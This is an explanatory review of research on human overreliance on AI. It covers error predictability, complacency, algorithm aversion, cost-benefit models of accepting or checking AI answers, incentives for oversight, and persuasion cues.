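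In a second experiment, 117 people assigned 60 problems to either a human or an AI and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans did better on easy problems (a 78 percent success rate to the AI's 66), and the AI did better on hard ones (66 percent to 23), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55 percent of people ended up with that policy, and 34 percent gave every problem to the AI. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", the figures were 73 and 15 percent. The groups were small, but even after sixty rounds of feedback, many people evidently still believed that an AI that was better at hard problems must be better at easy ones too.

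Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that sometimes misreads a question. In their example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install a car seat and advice on baby food are both useless answers, but a person would be much less likely to give the one about baby food. The 905 participants, who had or were expecting children, saw real errors that other parents had rated equally useless. Some saw errors a person might have made, and others saw stranger ones.

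The strange errors reduced belief in Dewey's performance by 80 percent more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39 percent of the people who had seen the strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the others. Only 1.3 percent went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3 percent of the others, but this difference is fragile because it reflects roughly six people against 15.

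The parenting experiment shows that strange mistakes put people off, but not that this reaction was wrong. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food might be worse than one that confuses buying a seat with installing one. The mathematics experiment is better evidence of a mistaken inference, because the researchers had measured how little a problem's difficulty for humans revealed about ChatGPT's performance.

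### Rare errors in current models

Models have improved enormously since 2023, but how hard people find a question still seems to be a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) compared people and 18 recent models on simple questions. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did comparatively badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. The researchers wrote all the questions to make models fail, so the relationship may be weaker for ordinary requests.

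The exam has 544 questions in 136 sets, each containing four versions of nearly the same problem. The five best models got between 96 and 98 percent right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, the top five averaged about 86 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, fell from 97.8 percent on a single try to 92.4 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked twelfth, fell from 91.2 to 63.0 percent.

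Errors like these are hard to learn from. When one of the 12 best models failed in a set of four versions, it usually failed on only one, so a user who had tried the other three would have had little warning. Asking again would help only sometimes, because across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Many wrong answers were also near misses, such as a count that was off by one, which a user would notice only by counting.

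If a model is wrong 3 percent of the time and the user notices a quarter of its errors, the user will notice about one mistake in every 133 answers. The exam's questions were drawn from ones that earlier models had failed, so users may notice mistakes even less often on everyday requests.

### Steady reliability and attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how the consistency of an automated system's reliability affects people's attention. Forty people operated a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they were responsible for catching any that it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for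 others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose automation had variable reliability. The constant group included people whose automation was steadily poor, so a predictable record may be enough to make people relax, even if it isn't a good one.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, no matter how consistently the automation performed. Over-trust alone does not easily explain this, because they had the same chance to form a mistaken belief about the system as people with other tasks. More likely, people with other tasks learned that they could leave the monitoring to the automation, and gave their attention to the steering and the fuel. A busy person who pastes in a chatbot's answer between two meetings may be doing something similar, although a chatbot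 has no dial that shows its mistakes.

### Does a better AI make people try less hard?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied this question with 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 job applications and decided whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to deserve an interview. The applications came from an international skills survey, so Dell'Acqua knew the applicants' real scores.

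Some recruiters worked alone, while others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75 percent, 85 percent or more than 99 percent of the time. Those with the AI learned from the instructions what accuracy to expect, and they tried it on eight practice applications with feedback. The results below come from the last 32 applications, which had no feedback, and are adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

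| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds spent on each application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85 percent AI followed it more often than those with the 75 percent AI and spent about 11 seconds less on each application. This fits the idea that people relax when a system has a good record. But recruiters with the 85 percent AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the clearest effect is that the 75 percent AI slowed people down. How often recruiters clicked to see more of an application barely differed between the groups.

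The extra care also seems to have faded. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about 12 seconds longer per application than the unaided group in the first half of the main task, but only about 8 seconds longer in the second half. The unaided group hardly changed its pace, so general tiredness doesn't explain the drop. Some recruiters may have checked less or become quicker at checking.

Dell'Acqua concludes that better AI can lead to worse decisions, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on time spent. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the 75 and 85 percent groups could easily be chance. The group with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes the results as "clear and striking",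 which is fair for the time spent but not for accuracy.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85 percent accurate AI would have done about ten points better without the recruiters. They overrode it in roughly a quarter of cases and were usually wrong to do so. By that standard they relied on it too little, which is surprising if they had stopped paying attention.

Collins also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentages. They described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some". The recruiters may have responded to those words more than to anything they saw the AI do. Collins expects a repeat of the experiment to reproduce the difference in time, but not the difference in accuracy.

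### When errors drive people away

Visible errors can instead lead people to give up on a good system. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in a statistical algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants had to choose whether to tie their earnings to an algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

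This seems to conflict with the finding by Biswas and colleagues that people update too slowly. However, their figure of about one half averages successes and failures, so people could still react more sharply to failures. They also asked participants to estimate accuracy, while Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to choose between two forecasters. A small loss of confidence can be enough to change that choice.

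Whether people become complacent or stop using a system seems to depend first on whether they notice its errors. Participants in the forecasting experiments could see how the algorithm had performed, but those in the flight simulator had to spot failures themselves while busy with other tasks. Once people notice an error, it probably matters whether a human would have made it, as the parenting experiment suggests.

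*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can nearly always edit an answer or ask for another, which may be one reason so many keep using systems they know make mistakes.

The timing of an error may matter too. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people saw a series of 14 images that an AI had classified, either for military security or to protect children on social media. Some saw no errors, while others saw one false alarm, mild or severe, that came first, last or at a random point.

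Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. Timing made little difference on its own, with average trust of 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one. Some people who saw a mistake on the first social-media image wrote that the correct answers afterwards had won their trust.

These results need some caution because the sharp drop in trust after a late, severe error was statistically reliable only in the military setting. People also rated their trust straight after the last image, so nobody knows how long the drop would have lasted. Freel and colleagues also cite an experiment with robots by Rossi and colleagues in which severe errors damaged trust more when they came at the beginning. Ordinary use seldom has a set end point, so correct answers after a bad one may restore a user's trust, but only if the user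 keeps using the system.

### A month with My AI

*Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) followed users' trust in My AI, the chatbot built into the messaging app Snapchat, outside the laboratory. The 27 participants were young Swedish or Norwegian adults with little experience of My AI. They used it however they liked for four weeks in 2024 and answered three surveys about it.

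Most users found My AI helpful for everyday things such as recommendations and ideas, and one was delighted with its carbonara recipe. But many were still reluctant to rely on it for scientific or factual questions, partly because it gave no sources. They seem to have judged it separately for each kind of task rather than applying one belief about it to all of them.

What counted as a failure depended on what people had expected. Participants who used My AI as a search tool compared it with other AI systems and were often disappointed. Those who thought of it as a social chatbot tolerated imprecise answers more, so two people could draw different lessons from the same vague reply.

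Over the four weeks, trust rose among some participants and fell among others. Some said that using My AI had come to feel more natural and that they had found new uses for it. Others became more critical as they noticed inaccuracies, advertising or how little they knew about what happened to their data, and several said they would stop using it when the study ended. The complaints about advertising and data had nothing to do with whether the answers were right, so a record of successes and failures would not have predicted them.

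The participants came from the researchers' own networks, and being asked about trust three times in a month probably made them more watchful than most users. Landerberg and colleagues did not measure how often My AI was right, so we can't tell whose trust ended up closest to its actual reliability. One participant reported after a month that her threshold for talking to the chatbot was lower, but she may have just got used to asking it things rather than come to trust it more.

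## Why would caring less about a task lead to more reliance on AI?

Two people can expect the same accuracy from a chatbot and still treat its answers differently. One works the problem out alone because the answer matters, while the other accepts the chatbot's answer because the work is tedious and little depends on it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice with a mathematical model adapted from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020). In the model, a rational person who knows exactly how accurate the AI is may accept its answer even when they could work out a better one.

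### Accept the answer or work it out

The user sees the AI's answer to a question and either accepts it or ignores it and solves the question alone. The choice depends on five quantities:

- P_AI, the probability that the AI's answer is right
- P_H, the probability that the user would be right when solving the question alone
- γ (gamma), the reward for a right final answer
- β (beta), the penalty for a wrong one
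- λ (lambda), the cost of the effort of solving it (unrelated to the λ in Dreyfuss and Raux's formula)

The reward and penalty can be non-monetary, such as pride in good work or a manager's annoyance, as long as both are measured in the same units as the effort.

Accepting takes no effort in this model, so on average the two options are worth:

value of accepting = P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

value of solving = P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

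Collecting the terms gives:

value of accepting = P_AI × (γ + β) − β

value of solving = P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ

Both lines contain −β, so it makes no difference to the comparison. The user accepts when P_AI × (γ + β) is at least P_H × (γ + β) − λ. Dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

accept when P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The sum γ + β is how much better off a person is being right than wrong. For example, someone who gains 3 for a right answer and loses 2 for a wrong one is better off by 5. This sum represents the stakes, which are small for a person who cares little about the task.

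The fraction λ/(γ + β) is therefore the effort relative to the stakes. It is also how much less accurate than the user the AI can be before the user stops accepting its answers. If solving took no effort, the fraction would be zero and the user would go with whichever was more accurate, the AI's answer or their own.

Suppose a user would be right 90 percent of the time alone, the AI is right 75 percent of the time, and solving a question takes 0.05 units of effort. Solving the question instead of relying on the AI raises the chance of a right answer by 15 percentage points, so the benefit is 0.15 times the stakes.

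| Stakes (γ + β) | Acceptance threshold | Benefit of solving | Cost of solving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Solve |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.075 | 0.05 | Solve |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Either |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.0375 | 0.05 | Accept |
| 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.0075 | 0.05 | Accept |

The user switches where the benefit equals the cost, at stakes of 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or one third. Below that point, the user gets 75 answers in 100 right instead of 90, though their opinion of the AI is the same in every row.

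In the last row the threshold is below zero, so the user would accept even an answer that was certain to be wrong. Many people behave this way when they fill in compulsory feedback forms with whatever gets them to the next page.

Bansal and colleagues set the reward at 1 and varied the penalty. If the user is always right and the effort cost is 0.5, raising the penalty from 1 to 5 raises the threshold from 0.75 to just over 0.91. They wanted to train AI systems that are most accurate on the answers people will accept, so they assumed that users follow the rule and did not test whether they do.

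### Where caring makes a difference

Only the ratio of effort to stakes matters in this model, so doubling the effort has the same effect as halving the stakes. An exhausted person who cares a lot may accept an answer as readily as a rested person who cares little. Holstein and colleagues are particularly concerned about medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where heavy caseloads make independent judgment harder and pay may not reflect its value.

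The model also implies a sudden switch. In the example, the stakes could fall from 1 to 0.4 without changing what the user does, but a small further drop would change it completely. Real people differ in ability and in how much they dislike effort, so a group would probably show a gradual trend. But an experiment that doubled people's pay could still find no effect if most of them stayed on the same side of their threshold.

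A user who knows that the AI is more accurate than they are will accept its answer however much they care about the task, because higher stakes raise the threshold for accepting towards the user's own accuracy, P_H, but never above it. As AI systems overtake their users on more tasks, the choice between accepting the AI's answer and solving the task oneself should depend less on how much people care.

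If people know how accurate the algorithm is, the model cannot explain why participants in the experiment by Filiz and colleagues turned down a more accurate algorithm more often when the consequences were more serious.

Caring about a task could also change how a person weighs the effort. Someone who enjoys writing birthday poems may count the effort as a benefit, which makes λ negative. The threshold then rises above P_H, and the person writes the poem even if the AI would write a better one. Ma and colleagues describe a possible example, a worker who kept a personally meaningful task despite believing that the AI was highly accurate. Tests with money raise the stakes without making the work more enjoyable, so they cover only part of what caring about a task involves.

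### When is it worth checking?

Most users have a third option, which is to accept the answer after looking it over. Checking can be worthwhile even when the AI is more accurate than the user, because people can often spot a mistake in work they could not have done as well themselves. The following rule is an invented illustration rather than a result from the literature:

check when c < q × d × L

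Here c is the time and effort checking takes, q is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would catch the error, and L is the loss the user avoids by catching it.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe use the same chatbot to prepare tables of figures, and it gets 10 percent of the tables wrong. Checking a table takes half an hour and catches 80 percent of errors. A missed error would mean ten hours of extra work for Ana or Chloe, but only two for Ben. Ana and Ben know the true error rate, while Chloe believes it is 2 percent.

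| | Believed chance of error (q) | Loss avoided (L) | Expected saving (q × d × L) | Cost of checking (c) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.10 | 10 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.5 hours | Check |
| Ben | 0.10 | 2 hours | 0.16 hours | 0.5 hours | Don't check |
| Chloe | 0.02 | 10 hours | 0.16 hours | 0.5 hours | Don't check |

Ben has little invested in the task, and Chloe over-trusts the chatbot. Both pass on about ten faulty tables in every hundred, compared with Ana's two, and nobody could tell Ben's work from Chloe's. Not checking saves Ben about 20 minutes per table on average, even after counting the extra work that errors cause him. Chloe loses about 18 minutes per table by not checking, because a check would take her 30 minutes and, at the true error rate, save her 48.

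The remedies also differ, as they did for the two office workers with the unread summaries. Chloe needs to know the true error rate, while Ben would start checking only if he would lose more than about six hours to a missed error.

Telling people the true error rate is a cleaner test than raising the stakes, because it changes the decision only for those who had misjudged the rate. Raising the stakes can also change Chloe's behaviour. She would check if she stood to lose more than about 31 hours from a missed error, even if she still believed that only 2 percent of tables were wrong. An experimenter who raises the stakes and sees more checking therefore can't conclude that people knew the error rate all along.

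In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish people with wrong beliefs about the AI's accuracy from people who have accurate beliefs but lack the motivation to process the information in front of them. They suggest telling the first group the AI's measured accuracy, and giving the second better incentives, clearer displays or prompts that make them think.

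Ben's accurate view of the chatbot may not last. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Ahana Biswas (2026) simulates people who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. The simulation assumes that users learn how good an answer was only when they verify it, and otherwise judge it too favourably. This assumption fits the earlier point that unnoticed errors make a system look more reliable. Someone who stops checking because a task doesn't matter could end up with Chloe's beliefs and still hold them when working on something more important.

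The effort of checking also depends on what the user has to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) point out that when an AI answers a comprehension question, reading its explanation takes about as much effort as answering the question from the passage. They argue that people will often skip such an explanation, and that this may be why many experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance.

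### How long to check

People also decide how carefully to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search for an error that may or may not be there, with diminishing returns as the search goes on. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above a break-even level:

break-even error rate = average time to find an error ÷ (time lost if it gets through − time to repair it)

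In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Checking therefore saves time on average only if the AI's error rate is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85 percent. If a missed error wasted only an hour of the worker's time, this break-even rate would be 5 ÷ 50, or 10 percent, and a well-informed worker would not check an AI that was wrong one time in twelve.

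When the AI's error rate is above the break-even rate, the worker does best to keep checking until the chance that an error gets through has fallen to the break-even rate. A more accurate AI therefore makes the work faster but not more accurate, until it is so accurate that checking stops altogether. How many errors get through depends on how much the worker stands to lose. With an AI that is wrong 15 percent of the time, the worker facing a 600-minute loss would pass on errors in under 1 percent of cases, and the worker facing a one-hour loss would do so in 10 percent.

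Lijo also calculates how much time workers lose by over-trusting AI. If the AI is wrong often enough to need careful checking, a worker who thinks it is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per task, but the extra errors outweigh that saving and leave a net loss of about 33 minutes. Distrusting the AI by the same factor wastes only about seven minutes. The figures depend on the assumed search times, but Lijo shows that over-trust never leads to more checking or fewer errors, whatever those times are.

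Real data may not show why people rely too much on AI. Lijo discusses an experiment in which consultants with AI finished a task faster than consultants without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right. The consultants with AI may have over-trusted it, or known its limits but seen little reason to be careful in an experiment. Lijo concludes that the published results can't distinguish between these explanations, and that a new experiment would have to vary the stakes or tell people the error rate.

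Lijo tried something similar with an AI model as the reviewer. When the instructions understated the drafts' error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Changing only the stated error rate was enough to produce careless work. However, the reviewer's instructions gave it explicit costs, which people rarely have.

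### Is it overreliance if it is rational?

In the worked example, the user with stakes of 0.25 gives up 0.0375 in expected benefit to save 0.05 in effort. Whether this counts as overreliance depends on the definition, and the label may seem unfair because the user saves more than they lose.

| Definition of overreliance | Result for this user |
|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong answer | Overreliance on about 25 answers in 100 |
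| Accepting an answer when one's own judgment is more accurate | Overreliance on every answer |
| Relying on the AI more than a rational person would, ignoring effort (Guo and colleagues) | Overreliance, with a loss of 0.0375 per question |
| Choosing a worse option than the best available, counting effort (Biswas's "regret") | No loss |

Biswas shows that counting accepted errors can be misleading, because some of what researchers count as overreliance is bad luck. Suppose that accepting the AI's answer is the best choice available, and that the AI is right 80 percent of the time, partly right 10 percent and wrong 10 percent. If a partly right answer counts as half an error, a user who always accepts has an average overreliance score of 0.15, despite making the best possible decision every time.

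The two measures can even rank situations in opposite orders. In Biswas's simulations of hard tasks, users with a poor AI had a higher overreliance score than users with a good one (0.28 against 0.12). But those with the poor AI lost less compared with the best available choice (0.17 against 0.44), partly because they would also have done badly alone.

Guo and colleagues assume that the user has already formed an answer before deciding whether to follow the AI. They therefore leave out the effort of forming one, and avoiding that effort is the main reason an uninterested user has for accepting the AI's answer. Their measure does at least show the size of the loss from following the AI. This loss is very small when the AI is almost as accurate as the user, whereas a simple count would give that choice the same weight as a serious misjudgment.

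Holstein and colleagues use "overreliance" to describe behaviour, so they can apply it to choices that they regard as rational. They accept that workers may give up a little accuracy to save effort when the stakes are low, but not in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice.

Real users may not have found the best balance between effort and accuracy. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people operating a flight simulator should have checked an automated task, given their other tasks. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than they could have, although they improved over time. Sensible use of limited attention therefore doesn't fully explain their lapses, but their improvement counts against complacency as the explanation.

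### When someone else pays for the mistake

Low-effort reliance on AI is rational only in the sense that it serves the user. Someone who doesn't check an AI-written summary may save ten minutes but mislead everyone who reads it.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this by giving a worker and an employer separate stakes. In its illustrative numbers, the worker is 14 points better off when a task succeeds than when it fails, and the employer is 26 points better off. The worker succeeds at 75 percent of tasks and the AI at 65 percent.

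Suppose that doing the task by hand costs the worker 3 points of effort, and that the worker is too bad at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile. Compared with doing the task by hand, giving it to the AI has these effects:

| | Worker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Lower chance of success | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Effort saved | +3.0 | +0.9 |
| **Total** | **+1.6** | **−1.7** |

The employer gains from the saved effort because it bears 30 percent of the cost, for example through pay. The worker in this example has no mistaken beliefs, so telling them how accurate the AI is would not change anything. Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in workers' ability to spot errors can determine whether they check. AI can therefore make good checkers more valuable to an employer and poor checkers less valuable.

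The effect can also occur when a professional gathers more evidence after hearing from the AI. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may be severely ill, at low risk, or likely to be harmed by the treatment. Without AI, the doctor runs tests first. Advice from an AI can make the doctor confident enough to skip tests that would have led to a better decision. In the model, the doctor is still no worse off overall because the saved effort makes up for the worse decisions, but the patient is worse off if the benefits of a good decision go to them.

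Chen, Lin and Huang prove that when there are only two possibilities to tell apart, such as ill or healthy, advice may reduce testing but never lowers the average quality of the decisions. With three or more possibilities, advice can lower that quality. Many experiments on AI advice ask people to choose between two options, so they may miss this kind of harm.

An employer could try to solve the problem by paying for accuracy, but this becomes more expensive as AI improves. Suppose a worker would want £1 for the effort of checking an answer, and checking always catches an error. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, checking changes one answer in ten, so a bonus for each correct answer must exceed £10 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1 percent it must exceed £100, and at 0.1 percent, £1,000. Nearly all of this money pays for answers the AI would have got right anyway.

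Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related work by Bastani and Cachon, who conclude that employers may either overpay for oversight or quietly lose it. If errors are rare and do little damage, an employer may be right to stop paying for checks. The problem is harder when errors are rare but do great damage, because the employer still wants someone to check. Paying for the checking itself may solve this, and Holstein and colleagues tested a bonus for working independently.

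Bansal and colleagues warn that their own rule, accepting an AI's answer whenever it is confident, can lead to "inappropriate transfers of responsibility" and be dangerous in practice, because a system with a good record can still fail in unexpected ways.

Holstein and colleagues' model penalizes the user's mistakes and the AI's equally, but a manager may be more forgiving of a mistake that came from the company's official AI tool. If the reward and the penalty are both 0.5 in the worked example with stakes of 1, the user solves the question alone, but would accept the AI's answer if the penalty for the AI's mistakes fell to 0.1. Employers who want people to check AI answers may need to be clear about who is responsible for the AI's errors.

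### What the model leaves out

Users seldom know how accurate an AI is on a particular question, so they judge it by its description and their past experience with it. In the worked example with stakes of 1, the threshold is 0.85, and a user who knows the AI is right 75 percent of the time solves the question alone. If the user wrongly believed it was right 88 percent of the time, they would accept its answer. Underestimating their own ability could have the same effect, because it lowers the threshold.

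People can also misjudge effort, because they have to decide whether to do a task before they start it. A tax form that looks like an hour's work may take ten minutes. At stakes of 0.25, the user in the example accepts the AI's answer because solving the task seems to take 0.05 in effort. If it would really have taken only 0.03, the correct threshold for accepting the answer would have been 0.78, and solving would have been the better choice. Such a user might know exactly how reliable the AI is and still rely on it too much by their own standards.

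People may also rely more on AI when they see colleagues accept its answers without checking. When Biswas built this effect into simulations, average overreliance rose from about 0.30 to about 0.51. Because the simulations assume that people copy each other, they show how far the habit could spread rather than whether it does.

The most serious doubt is whether people weigh effort against reward at all. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that they do, giving the example that people rarely use a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss. They describe the weighing as subconscious and say that how much effort a task seems to take depends on the person. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute by observation alone, because whenever someone accepts a wrong answer, one can say that the effort felt too great. Experimenters can test the theory by changing the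 effort or the reward and predicting the result in advance.

Deciding whether to check an answer also takes effort. Someone who asks a chatbot fifty questions a day is unlikely to assess the stakes of each one, and may get into the habit of accepting every answer because most of the questions are trivial. They would then accept the answer to an important question without checking it. Neither low investment in the task nor over-trust explains this, because they care about the answer and would readily admit that the chatbot makes mistakes.

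## What do people go by when they do not check an answer?

Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer without checking it may be going by its length, confident wording or list of references. Psychologists who study persuasion call such features peripheral cues, and have argued since about 1980 that people rely on them more when an issue matters less to them. If the same is true of AI answers, low task investment affects which answers people accept as well as how often they check. People would accept a wrong answer more readily if it had these features.

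### The elaboration likelihood model

The best-known theory of this kind comes from Petty and Cacioppo's *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, where "elaboration" means careful thought about information relevant to an issue. A person who elaborates a lot forms an opinion by weighing the arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route to persuasion. A person who elaborates little takes the peripheral route and relies on something simpler, such as who is speaking. In their example, the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform. One citizen works out their own taxes under the new system, while another supports the plan because the Secretary seems credible. Most people fall somewhere between these extremes.

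Elaboration takes both motivation and ability. Motivation rises with personal relevance and with need for cognition, a stable tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Ability depends on factors such as knowledge of the subject and freedom from distraction. When either is low, people rely more on cues and less on arguments. A patient who cares a great deal about a diagnosis but can't follow the medical reasoning may go by an answer's confident tone, just as a bored person might, so going by cues doesn't by itself show that someone doesn't care.

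The theory also assumes that people want their opinions to be correct. That fits someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot, but perhaps not an office worker who forwards a summary without reading it and has no opinion about it.

### An exam next year or in ten years

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the theory on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students listened to a recording which argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The experimenters varied three things:

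- **Relevance.** Some students read that the university might make the change the following year, and others that it would come in ten years, too late to affect them.
- **Arguments.** The strong version used statistics and other data. The weak one relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author who had taken a comprehensive exam and now had a prestigious job.
- **Source.** The report behind the recording supposedly came either from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school.

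The table shows the students' support for the exam on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average for everyone in the study. A separate group that heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, expert | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, expert | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

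Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 points on average, and an expert source raised it by only about 0.1. Among students the exam could not affect, strong arguments raised support by about 0.3 points and an expert source by about 0.7. A weak case from an expert is the nearest thing to a plausible but wrong AI answer, and it left the unaffected students mildly in favour and the others mildly against. With about 18 students in each group, however, that difference was not statistically reliable, and the overall finding about expertise was only just reliable.

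Students remembered as many of the arguments when the issue did not affect them as when it did. The unaffected students had apparently listened without weighing what they heard. Similarly, someone who can repeat what a chatbot told them may never have asked whether it made sense.

Other experiments found much the same pattern. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, used magazine advertisements in which either a sports celebrity or an ordinary citizen endorsed a product. Chaiken (1980) found that a likable speaker swayed people who had little involvement in the issue, while the number of arguments swayed those who were more involved.

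### How well has the theory held up?

Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter combined 134 results and broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. Individual findings have been less dependable. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* reports that experiments on whether personal stakes make people weigh arguments impartially had given "somewhat unstable results".

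Two large replications tested a related prediction, that people with a high need for cognition respond more to the quality of arguments. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* describes an attempt with 2,365 participants. Strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but need for cognition did not reliably affect the size of that difference. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then used a revised procedure with 1,219 people in nine places and found the predicted effect. It was much smaller than in the original study, accounting for only about 2 percent of the variation in people's opinions. Neither replication varied how relevant the issue was to participants, so they provide only indirect evidence about the exam experiment.

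Critics also doubt that there are two routes. According to Simply Psychology, Kruglanski and Thompson objected that the arguments in early experiments were long and complicated while the cues were short and simple, so uninvolved people may have used whatever was easiest to take in. On this view, an expert's several-page résumé would influence only people who were thinking hard. The dispute matters less for AI answers than for psychology, because both theories predict that a user who cares little will go by what they can see at a glance.

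A harder problem is that researchers seldom measure elaboration directly. When good arguments persuade people, researchers usually infer that those people thought carefully. But that persuasion is the result the theory is supposed to explain.

### The photocopier and the empty reason

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports an experiment that people often cite as evidence that almost any reason will persuade someone to grant a request. An experimenter approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard "because I'm in a rush", and some heard "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why the experimenter should go first. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

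| Agreed to the request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a small request without considering its content, but start to think when agreeing would take some effort. Similarly, when a question hardly matters, people might accept an AI answer because it comes with an explanation, even if the explanation gives no real reason.

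The samples are too small to support much. The 93 percent is 14 people out of 15, and the 60 percent is 9 out of 15. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated that the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points more for small favours than for large ones, with a standard error of 19. The claim about caring depends on this gap, which chance could fairly easily produce. Over small and large favours together, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5 to 50 percent, with a standard error of 11 points.

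Folkes's partial replications in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) did not reproduce the result. People were less willing to give way to someone who said they didn't want to wait than to someone who said they felt really sick, so they evidently listened to the reason. In two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, requests with reasons like not wanting to wait also got less agreement than the requests from the original experiment. Groups that small could have missed a real effect, so this doesn't settle whether an empty reason works. Langer and colleagues replied that people are mindful on some occasions and not on others, which is surely true, but it's hard to see what result could count against it.

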